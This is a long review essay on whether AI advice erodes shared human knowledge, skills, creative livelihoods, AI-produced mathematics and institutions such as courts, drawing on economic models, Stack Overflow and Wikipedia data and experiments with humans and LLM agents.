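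Nobody knows whether real people are above or below 1.25. Cutting effort by more than a third because the reward fell by a tenth would be a strong reaction. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to react less strongly than that, because licensing, liability and reputation keep them learning. They expect stronger reactions where nobody checks whether people have learned. They suggest testing this by comparing teams that get AI at different times and counting what each team shares publicly. They would count people who share less separately from those who stop sharing, because they think the second group matters more for collapse.

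### Why better advice can lead to worse decisions

AI advice can make people worse off even without a trap. The table applies the model's equations with c set to 2. The other values are round numbers chosen for illustration, so only the pattern matters. To decide well, a person has to get both the general question and their own case right.

| Precision of AI advice | General question right | Own case right | Both right |
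|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 69% | 61% | 42% |
| 1 | 61% | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 46% | 94% | 43% |
| 5 | 33% | 98% | 32% |

Moderately precise advice helps because people gain more on their own cases than they lose in general knowledge. Once they get their own cases right 94% of the time, more precise advice helps little with those cases, but general knowledge continues to decline. At a precision of 5, people make fewer good decisions than they did without AI, and they are worse off even after counting the effort they save. Each person's choice to learn less is still reasonable, because their own learning adds almost nothing to general knowledge.

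The decline to 32% depends on the strong assumption that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. The assumption suits advice that a person has to interpret, but it is less suited to an instruction like "soak these roots for 30 hours", which a cook can follow without knowing why. People who follow such instructions could keep making good decisions while understanding very little, as long as the AI's knowledge stayed up to date.

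Shared knowledge might not persist when people rely on AI advice. AI systems get much of their general knowledge from people, although one model holds the accuracy of their advice constant even when people stop learning. Kallel and El Louadi expect the advice to deteriorate too, and they consider this the most useful prediction to test because a more optimistic theory wouldn't make it. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and Akçay (2026) raise a similar concern, starting from the deterioration of AI systems. In their model, people choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and doing nothing. The effect on welfare depends on how much incentive people had to do the task without AI and how severe model collapse is.

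### Pooling knowledge, or making advice less precise

Acemoglu and colleagues examine two remedies. The first is to pool what people learn more widely, for instance through public forums and open repositories. If one cook's discovery reaches a thousand villages instead of one, the same effort adds more to shared knowledge, which in turn gives everybody more reason to learn. In the model, this always makes people better off, but the gains diminish. Once pooling is good, each tenfold increase in it raises the accuracy of advice that a society can tolerate by the same amount.

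This conflicts with Zhong and colleagues' proposal to keep groups fairly separate to remedy the loss of variation. Who does the pooling may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that replacing specialized local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. Forums where people can read each other's reasoning are therefore a safer way to pool knowledge than one chatbot that learns from everybody.

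In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets reward private predictions much more than checking claims or building common knowledge, and proposes that universities and other public institutions do that work.

The other remedy is to make AI advice less precise by adding random errors to it. In the version that Acemoglu and colleagues find best, a regulator first bans the advice so that people rebuild their general knowledge, then allows it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, describes both phases as generally necessary. In the original paper, the temporary ban is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough. If knowledge has already fallen too far, even a ban may not restore it.

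Capping accuracy would leave a regulator little room for error. When pooling is very good and c is 1.2, the best accuracy is about 83% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who overestimated that level by more than 20% would set the cap too high and cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. The cap would also give some patients worse advice today to protect knowledge that others will need later. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to check each other's compliance. They think limits within a single profession are more realistic, since several professions already restrict how their members give advice.

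### Would grandmothers prevent a collapse?

Everyone in the model is the same age and learns only to solve their own problem. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that human societies have never looked like that. According to work Robbins cites, about a third of adult women in every population anthropologists have studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Much of their work is passing on what they know, and their reward is seeing their dependents and apprentices do well and being respected. AI advice doesn't take that reward away. The same could be true of many teachers.

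People like this add a fixed amount to λE even when everyone else has stopped learning, so the stock can never settle at zero. Because of the square root, even a small contribution has a large effect. In the example with a Σ² of 0.5, an inflow of 0.02, only 4% of the original inflow of 0.5, would keep the stock at about 0.19, or a quarter of its original level.

Robbins would therefore have senior experts check AI output and feed their corrections back into the systems, rather than make the advice worse to force people to learn for themselves.

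The weakness of this reply is that today's grandmothers were once young cooks who had to test roots themselves. If young people stop learning, there will be no knowledgeable old people left a few decades later. Grandmothers could slow a collapse by a generation or two, which may be long enough to do something about it, but the contribution that the formula treats as fixed would eventually shrink too.

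### When AI adds general knowledge itself

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi consider its most vulnerable assumption. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted protein structures that any biologist can use, and AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In an extension of the model, AI generates knowledge without human effort, which adds a constant s to the formula:

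1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE + s) + Σ².

This removes the zero state the way Robbins's grandmothers do. If people stopped learning entirely but AI discoveries contributed 0.25 per period, the stock would settle at 0.59, the same level as when people kept up half their original effort. More accurate advice still reduces the stock in this version because people learn less.

But the extension treats the accuracy of advice and the flow of discoveries as separate, when a more capable model is likely to increase both. Kallel and El Louadi link the two in their simplified version and find that the stock of knowledge can then rise as AI improves, if AI's discoveries outweigh the human effort it displaces. AI can also increase how much human effort adds to the stock, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

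The balance probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to add the most where a computer can check the result, and a computer can't quickly check whether a treatment is still safe after ten years. In the model, the stock of shared knowledge helps people interpret advice, which it can only do if people understand it. A proof that no mathematician has understood doesn't help anybody interpret advice, even though it is in the public record.

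### Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people have stopped sharing what they learn comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports fewer than 1,000 questions a month, based on the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
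| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions on Stack Overflow began falling long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing beginners' questions as duplicates. But the decline sped up from an average of about 0.6% a month before ChatGPT's release to about 10% a month afterwards. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). An early study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi describe, provides better evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the decline. It found that questions fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

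The company replies that people have only changed how they access its knowledge. It reports, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also say they ask more advanced ones. The site may well have lost mostly easy or repetitive questions, which would be a smaller loss than the totals suggest. Still, September's total was less than 1% of the total for November 2022. If at least 1% of questions were advanced back then, the number of advanced questions has fallen too.

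Programmers still solve problems, but they now solve many of them in private chats and company wikis, where the next person with the same bug can't find the answer. Kallel and El Louadi caution that one can't tell from the count of questions whether knowledge has been lost or has moved elsewhere. Some of it may return to the public indirectly if AI companies train later models on those chats.

Experts, as well as beginners, are leaving online communities. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. This is hard to reconcile with Robbins's account, in which experts keep contributing when novices stop. Perhaps the experts left because there were fewer questions worth answering,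 in which case even experts who are willing to help need novices to keep asking.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has suffered less so far. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced visits from search to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes how the researchers measured this. A drop in readers doesn't necessarily mean a loss of knowledge, but some readers do become editors. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that both reading and writing declined on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute for Wikipedia.

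Contributors' motives may explain the contrast with Stack Overflow. Someone who posts a question about a bug mainly wants to fix it, which AI can do, while someone who writes an encyclopedia article mostly wants the article to exist. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* article, describes volunteers who wrote about minor roads, left when other editors deleted their work, and started their own website about highways. AI advice won't discourage people like that, but unreliable AI text can waste their time, because Wikipedia's editors now have to check large amounts of it.

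### Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them?

The model also assumes that people learn less when they use AI, and some evidence supports this. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who wrote essays with an LLM showed less connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote without one, and most of them couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later wrote without AI, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi call this weak evidence, because the study was small and short and neuroscientists disagree about what lower connectivity means.

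Experience seems to affect whether people keep what they gain from training with AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) describes a field experiment led by the economist David Autor in which patent lawyers trained with an AI assistant and later worked without it. Senior lawyers kept their gains, while junior lawyers on average did not. The juniors may have been no less skilled than before they started, but an employer who saw only their AI-assisted work could easily have believed that they were learning.

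Other studies are more encouraging. AI assistance helped customer-support agents resolve problems faster, and the least experienced agents gained the most. If people use the time they save to tackle harder problems and share the results, general knowledge could grow. Kallel and El Louadi consider such growth one of the findings that would refute the model, but the studies measured how much work people did, not what they added to general knowledge.

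### Who trains the next experts?

People may also never get the chance to learn. Ide (2025), as summarized by Acemoglu and colleagues, models firms that automate entry-level tasks. In many jobs, beginners work beside experts and pick up tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. A law firm that gives its routine drafting to AI saves on junior lawyers' salaries but also removes the work that would have trained them to become senior lawyers. In Ide's model, automating entry-level tasks can reduce long-run growth.

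A single firm has little reason to prevent this if it expects to hire experts trained by other firms. Fetzer suspects that something similar happened to skilled trades in Britain, where employers invested less in training workers who could easily take their skills elsewhere. Fetzer gives no data for this, but if this suspicion is right, a society can lose practical knowledge this way without AI.

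Rijo (2026), in *Paper cites Stanford data*, describes a related argument by Nolan Lovett about beginners who do have jobs. Lovett worries that if they use AI for their early tasks, they may never develop the judgment they will later need to check its work.

Wage data are mixed on whether learning still pays. SmarterArticles reports on a study by Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, which found that in American occupations highly exposed to AI, the pay gain from a year of schooling had fallen by about 7% of its earlier value since ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that AI reduces the reward for learning. But early-career experience became more valuable, and experience lost value only after about 18 years. Young people therefore have more reason to get practical experience, provided that somebody will still hire them, while the veterans on whom Robbins relies to pass on their knowledge now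 earn less for it.

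## Do people keep practicing and learning where machines are better?

Huge numbers of people still play chess, nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion, and professional Go players have improved since AlphaGo beat one of the best. So people can keep practicing a skill and getting better at it after machines surpass them. But people play games for their own sake, and the outlook is worse for work that customers buy for its output, such as translation and illustration. Mathematics is somewhere in between, and in 2026 AI began to prove theorems much faster than mathematicians can understand them.

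### A strategy that machines found and people kept

A machine's discovery becomes part of human culture when people learn it and pass it on to others who never saw the machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,155 people that tested whether this happens.

Participants moved through networks of 12 points joined by links. They made ten moves on each network, and each move changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. They could see only the links leading out of their current point. The obvious approach was to go back and forth along links worth 200 points, which earned 2,000 points at most. The best approach was to start with three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each of the seven remaining moves could earn 400, for a total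 of 2,650. The networks kept changing, so memorizing one route didn't help.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. The machines had practiced on 1,000 networks, which took about five minutes, while people in the first generation had practiced on six.

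Each later player saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched and repeated the chosen player's moves on four networks, then recorded new games for the next generation to watch. Players knew that some of the earlier players might be machines, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned it from a machine. In nine of these populations, someone used it in every later generation, while the other six lost it before the end.

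The learners applied the strategy to networks they had never seen, so they weren't just repeating moves. About 40% of learners in the mixed populations also described in writing the idea of accepting losses, compared with 2% in the human-only ones. People who hadn't learned it often dismissed it, and one wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." More practice might not have changed their minds, because people in the first generation avoided losses more as they went on.

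The benefit continued after the machines were gone but seems to have shrunk. Brinkmann and colleagues estimate that people in the mixed populations scored 405 more points per network than people in the human-only ones in the second generation, and 229 more in the fifth, though both estimates are imprecise.

A small group can easily lose even a useful strategy by chance. Suppose only one of eight players knows it, and a learner who studies that player's games has a 40% chance of picking it up. Each learner sees five of the eight players, so the player who knows the strategy is among the choices 5/8 of the time. The chance of learning it from her is then 25%, and the chance that all eight learners miss it is 0.75⁸, or 10%. That risk comes back in every generation where only one person knows the strategy. In a larger population, many people would usually know it.

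By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a chain that led back to a machine. None of the people in the first generation had any lasting influence. This did no harm in a game with one best strategy, but it could wipe out useful alternatives in a craft where different people's methods have different strengths.

The experiment also lacked two conditions that matter outside the laboratory, room for improvement and continued access to the machines. The machines' strategy was already the best possible, so the result is evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but little evidence about whether they can improve on one. The machines also disappeared after one generation, so anyone who wanted a high score had to learn. If players could have asked a machine for each move, some would probably have done so and learned nothing. Players also had a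 financial reason to teach well, because their bonus depended partly on how well their learners did.

### Hard to find, possible to learn, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine can permanently change how people solve problems only if its strategy meets three conditions. The strategy must be hard for people to discover, and people must be able to learn it, pass it on, and see that it works better.

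In some of the pilot experiments, the strategy was so easy to discover that people didn't need the machine. When discovery is hard, the machine's advantage can be large. In the simulations, people get ten tries each and spend 1% of them looking for the unusual strategy. If each of those tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that anybody finds the strategy in 20 generations of 20 people is about 4%. Five machines that make 1,000 tries each, and spend half of them on the unusual strategy, have a 92% chance of finding it.

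If a strategy is too hard to learn, it doesn't survive without the machine. Other pilot studies used strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, and people could neither learn them nor pass them on. Brinkmann and colleagues put AlphaFold in this category. Biologists use its predictions but haven't yet gained new intuitions about how proteins fold, so they need the program each time.

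The experiment made the third condition easy to meet by showing everybody's scores, and 87% of learners chose the highest-scoring player. In simulations where learners paid less attention to scores, or where luck affected the scores more, the best strategy neither spread nor lasted. Many real benefits are harder to see than a score. If an AI system designed a way to soak cassava that prevented nerve disease decades later, neighbors comparing meals wouldn't notice any difference.

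### Go and chess

Go meets all three conditions. AlphaGo found moves that people had missed for centuries, professionals could study them, and the game's result shows who played better.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) introduced a measure of how players responded, which compares the quality of a person's move with that of the move a superhuman program would choose in the same position. The program must be better than the players, because a program of equal strength couldn't identify a move better than its own.

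After AlphaGo, professional Go players made better moves, and they more often made moves nobody had made before in that position. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether players had simply memorized the program's choices. They removed every human move that matched the AI's best move from the analysis, and found that the remaining moves had also improved sharply.

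That result suggests that players learned something general, though it can't fully rule out memorization, because a player who has memorized the AI's opening may reach positions that are easier to play well. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or just accompanied it. Brinkmann and colleagues cite work by Beheim on Go openings, in which the changes since AlphaGo look less strange against the game's long history.

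Lee Sedol retired from professional Go three years after losing to AlphaGo and gave the existence of unbeatable AI as a reason. But the game can stay healthy after a champion retires, as long as other players take over.

Chess players have faced stronger machines for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a free program on a phone now plays better than any human. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members at the end of 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Not all of these members are active players, since many people open an account and never return. The pandemic and a popular television series also brought in many players, so the growth doesn't show that machines made chess more popular, but it does make it hard to argue that they ruined the game.

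Audiences also still follow human chess players. Programs play better chess against each other than people do in any world championship match, but viewers mostly want to see people compete, make mistakes and recover from them. Programs can make human games easier to follow, because a spectator who doesn't understand a position can see the program's estimate of who is winning.

Strong players use the same programs to prepare. Schut and colleagues (2025), whose work Brinkmann and colleagues describe, extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. Grandmasters could apply some of these concepts after seeing only a few examples. A promising way to find ideas that people can learn is to check first whether one AI system can teach them to another. Extracting concepts addresses the second condition, since a discovery that people can't use in its original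 form may become learnable once somebody isolates the idea behind it.

### Can mathematicians absorb AI proofs?

A mathematical proof remains useful even when no machine is available, but only to people who can understand it. When an OpenAI model disproved a prominent conjecture in discrete geometry, outside mathematicians were able to check the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and its background, according to OpenAI.

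Such care is much harder to give to hundreds of proofs at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose training had begun on August 28 had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. On October 6, the company published a larger batch in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

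The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, tried to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. She had worked toward proving the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read" without AI help. Some of its citations were irrelevant, and its central construction was unlike anything researchers in the field had used. She suspects that a more natural proof exists.

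Other proofs may be easier to learn from. The researcher Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that an AI proof of the full result starts where his paper ended and goes beyond its limits. He still expects to need time to digest it, but an expert who already knows the first half of an argument has a much better chance of learning the second half.

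### Checking is now faster than understanding

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof if somebody translates it into a formal language such as Lean, breaking each argument into very small steps. Until recently, this translation took experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the same job took 30 hours.

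Formal checking makes it much easier to trust a proof that nobody has read, but only part of the October release had it. Quanta Magazine counted about a third of the results as formally checked, while Leech and colleagues counted 42%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later and revised 14 others. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, traces all three withdrawals to a single wrong sign. The model had used +1 where it needed −1, and two other manuscripts relied on the same construction.

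A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving anybody a usable idea. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days and would probably teach the reader very little. Aaronson predicts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". He expects this to take years.

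A paper from the same month on minimum spanning trees shows a more manageable division of labor. Researchers had wanted a faster way for decades to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song got the main ideas from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then checked the argument, simplified it and rewrote it more clearly, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Other researchers therefore received a paper that three people understood and had written for human readers.

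OpenAI has started to treat this work as a separate stage. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published on October 26, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to understand three new results. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Verge*, OpenAI published the mathematical result for researchers to study as they liked, said it would form an outside group to interpret the computer science result, and held back the physics result until a panel of experts decided how to release it. Some researchers were annoyed that a company was choosing who would oversee their field's work.

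### Cheap proofs and expensive understanding

Producing a proof now costs far less than understanding one. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, each success still cost only about $1,100 to $11,000.

The Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI is contributing $5 million plus models and computing power, while Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to its Claude models, according to 新智元. If all $15 million went toward understanding the 372 results, each would get about $40,000, enough for a workshop or a few months of an expert's time. The money also has to cover later results.

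Suppose a team of three needs four months to understand one result and explain it well. A hundred such teams would finish 25 results a month, so the October release would take them about 15 months. If AI produced more than 25 comparable results a month in the meantime, the backlog would grow. The four-month figure is only illustrative, but the teams would need to work several times faster to keep up with even one such release every few months.

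Mathematicians therefore probably can't absorb everything at the present rate, but they never did before AI either. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine notes that no human had fully understood it, yet mathematicians used the result for decades. When the company Axiom Math recently had AI formalize the proof, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

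It matters more whether people understand the ideas that later work depends on. People can choose which proofs to study first, and AI can speed up the reading as well as the proving. When Moshkovitz couldn't find two essential claims in the Unique Games paper, she asked Astra, which pieced them together from passages scattered throughout it. But by the time people understand this year's ideas, AI systems may have built several rounds of new work on them. People would then need the AI to explain each new result, and might lose the ability to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

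Learning how the AI found its proofs is harder still. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts, along with summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the October results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the company revealed almost nothing about its procedure. A young Go player can at least play thousands of games against the program and see how it responds, but a mathematician who sees only a finished proof learns little about which approaches failed or why the successful one seemed worth trying.

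People may still want to do mathematics, just as they still want to play Go. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas, because AI could check those ideas and carry them out. But many mathematicians developed such ideas by spending years on problems that AI can now solve in an afternoon, so the field would need another way to train beginners.

### Do people value work because a human made it?

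Art has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to show which work is better, so much depends on whether audiences care who made it. Experiments suggest that they do, at least when someone tells them who made it. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 AI-made pictures, each randomly labeled as made by a human or by an AI. People liked the pictures labeled as human-made more and rated them higher for beauty, depth and monetary worth.

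The preference for human work can vanish when people don't know whether a person or AI made it. Porter and Machery (2024) asked people with no special knowledge of poetry to tell poems by famous poets from AI imitations. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group rated the AI poems higher overall, but people who believed a poem came from AI rated it lower than people who didn't. The AI poems were probably easier to understand on a quick reading, which may not be what experienced readers look for.

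So people seem to value the fact that a person made the work, or something they infer from that, such as effort or real experience. But people can rate a picture more highly without being willing to pay more for it. A preference for human work protects artists only if customers will pay enough extra for it and can trust labels that say a person made it.

Suppose a café owner would pay $50 more for a poster if she knew a person had made it. If only 60% of the posters sold as human-made are, the label is worth about $30 to her. An illustrator who has to charge $200 more than an AI service would lose the job, even though she prefers human art. The same preference could easily lead her to buy a friend's painting, because she knows who made it and would never have considered an AI version.

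Reliable labels showing whether a person or a machine made something would therefore help preserve human work, but not where few people care about the difference, as with the diagrams in a washing machine manual.

### What is happening to creators' incomes

In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. 37% of illustrators and 43% of translators said it had reduced the value of their income. Only 787 members responded, and people who had lost work had more reason to answer. But the survey is nearly three years old, and image generators and translation systems have become much better since.

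Data on freelancers don't depend on who chooses to respond. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) compared freelancers on the website Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, writers and editors got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month relative to freelancers in less affected fields. Freelancers with excellent records did no better, and may have done worse. This matters for cumulative culture because in Henrich's model everyone else learns from the best performers, so if they leave, the next generation starts from a lower level of skill.

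For translators, the effect began before chatbots. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared parts of the United States and found that translator jobs grew more slowly where the use of Google Translate had grown faster. They estimate that without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The estimate covers employment, not pay, and mostly concerns systems much weaker than today's.

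For musicians, the largest estimates of income lost to AI are forecasts. A 2024 study for CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties, predicted that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue to AI by 2028. CISAC represents creators, so it has an interest in the result, and nobody has yet confirmed a loss on that scale.

Streaming data suggest that AI tracks still compete little with human musicians directly, because they get few genuine plays. Based on the plays Deezer reports, AI tracks would take at most $4.50 of every $1,000 in royalties from human musicians if the service divided royalties by plays and caught all the fraud. If it caught none, they could take up to $30.

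But much of musicians' work doesn't depend on what listeners choose. An advertiser who needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar can have AI generate it, and viewers will probably never ask who played it. Streaming figures don't include these losses, which could fall hardest on musicians who pay their rent with commercial jobs while they work on their own songs.

### Why games and concerts are poor guides

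Chess spectators want to watch people compete, so a stronger machine is no substitute for human players. But someone who needs a contract translated wants an accurate translation, and usually doesn't care whether a person or a machine produced it.

Chess organizers also ban players from consulting a program during a game and punish those who do, so a professional needs to beat only other people to win prizes. Translators have no such protection, because clients can use a machine instead, and a translator who refuses to use one may be slower and more expensive than colleagues who do.

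Concerts resemble chess in this respect. Fans pay to be in the same room as a singer whose songs they already have at home. But many singers become good enough to draw a crowd through years of less glamorous work. If machines take over that work, the market for stars could thrive while fewer people have any chance of becoming one.

The distinction also applies within a single occupation. A literary translator whose name helps sell a novel is in a different position from someone who translates safety instructions, though the same person may do both. If translators currently rely on income from instructions to support their work on novels, automating the instructions could reduce the number of literary translators even if no reader prefers AI-translated novels.

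People who lose their income can continue as amateurs, and many will. They would still practice, but they may find it harder to improve. Somebody who translates for five hours a week needs eight years to get as much practice as a professional working 40-hour weeks gets in one. Some fields have always relied on gifted amateurs, but few surgeons or violinists reach the highest level in their spare time.

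People may or may not keep doing mathematics, depending on what universities and funders think they are paying for. They can buy theorems from an AI company for a few thousand dollars each, but they will still need mathematicians if they want people who understand the theorems and can teach them. The Simons Foundation has made a small bet on that kind of work.

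## Can norms and institutions survive when AI systems make the decisions?

A norm is a shared rule, such as waiting one's turn, that people follow partly because they expect others to, so nobody can keep one going alone. Norms and institutions can probably survive AI that advises people. They are at much greater risk if people stop taking part in decisions, because each generation learns the rules by taking part.

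### What keeps a norm alive

Customers outside a busy bakery wait in line because they expect others to wait and expect complaints if they cut ahead. A child learns this by standing in line with his father and hearing what people say when someone cuts ahead.

Because these expectations depend on each other, a norm can collapse faster than people change their minds about it. If customers see several people cut in line and nobody objects, they may stop waiting their turn even though they all still think waiting is fair. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research showing that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have.

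A norm can also fade without anybody breaking it. Suppose the bakery introduces an app that gives each customer a pickup time. The service may be fairer, and few people will miss the line. But children no longer see how a line works, and on the day the app fails, the customers have less practice at deciding who goes first. This loss hardly matters for buying bread, but it would matter more for a norm like hearing both sides before blaming somebody.

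### What institutions add

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) defines an institution as the norms and values people share across a field such as medicine, education or law. Hospitals, schools and courts are the organizations that put those norms into practice.

Institutions do several things that a single norm can't. They assign roles, so people know who may decide and who is responsible. They keep precedents, earlier decisions that guide later ones. They give officials discretion when a rule fits a case badly, let the losing side appeal, and train their officials' successors.

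Institutions can also change their purpose. The March of Dimes began as a charity to fight polio. After the vaccine succeeded, the charity turned to preventing birth defects and premature birth. To change like that, an organization needs people who understand what it is for, as well as what it does.

### A court that hands over its work

Imagine a housing court where ten judges decide 10,000 eviction cases a year, or about five per judge each working day.

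At first, the judges hear and decide every case, and AI only writes the opinions. Tenants and landlords lose little. Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* describes a judicial opinion as an exercise of government power and the single judge's signature as just a convention. On that view, who typed the opinion matters less than whether somebody with authority made the decision. But future judges get worse training, because young clerks learn legal reasoning by drafting opinions. Judges may also miss flaws in their own reasoning, since people sometimes discover that an argument doesn't work only when they try to write it down.

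AI systems already produce some legal scholarship. TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) presents a law review article that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote in less than an hour from a prompt by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk Law. A student who spent a semester writing such an article would also have learned how to write others.

Next, AI reads each file and recommends an outcome, which a judge approves. The city then cuts the number of judges from ten to two. Each now has 25 cases a day, or less than 20 minutes per case. The judges formally keep their discretion, but they have little time to notice that a tenant fell behind on her rent because she was in the hospital.

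In the third stage, AI decides the cases, and whoever loses can appeal to a human judge. If 3% of cases go to appeal, human judges decide 300 cases a year instead of 10,000. These come mostly from tenants and landlords with the time and money to appeal, so the precedents that human judges set reflect an unusual group. Appeal judges have also often started as trial judges, and after a generation nobody will have that experience.

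Finally, AI decides the appeals as well. The court may be faster and more consistent than ever, and perhaps fairer. But no one in the court can correct a decision, and people can change how it applies the law only from outside, for instance through the legislature. They might keep obeying its rulings, as drivers obey a traffic light.

In this example, training is the first safeguard to disappear, and appeal to a human, the one officials are most likely to promise, is the last. A court could therefore look well protected for decades while it ran out of people able to hear the appeals.

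### Can AI agents form conventions of their own?

Once the tenant and the landlord both use AI agents, the agents will deal with each other too. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether such agents develop conventions, the unwritten and arbitrary patterns of behavior that a group shares. In the main experiment, 24 copies of an LLM met in random pairs. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five meetings, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Yet the groups settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

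The groups also had preferences that their members didn't seem to have. Copies of Llama 3.1 chose Q and M almost equally often when they had no memory, but by their third meeting they had begun to favor M, and groups tended to settle on it. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed this preference.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The number needed to convert the rest of the group depended on the model and the letter, ranging from one agent in a group of 48 (2%) to 16 in a group of 24 (67%). In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

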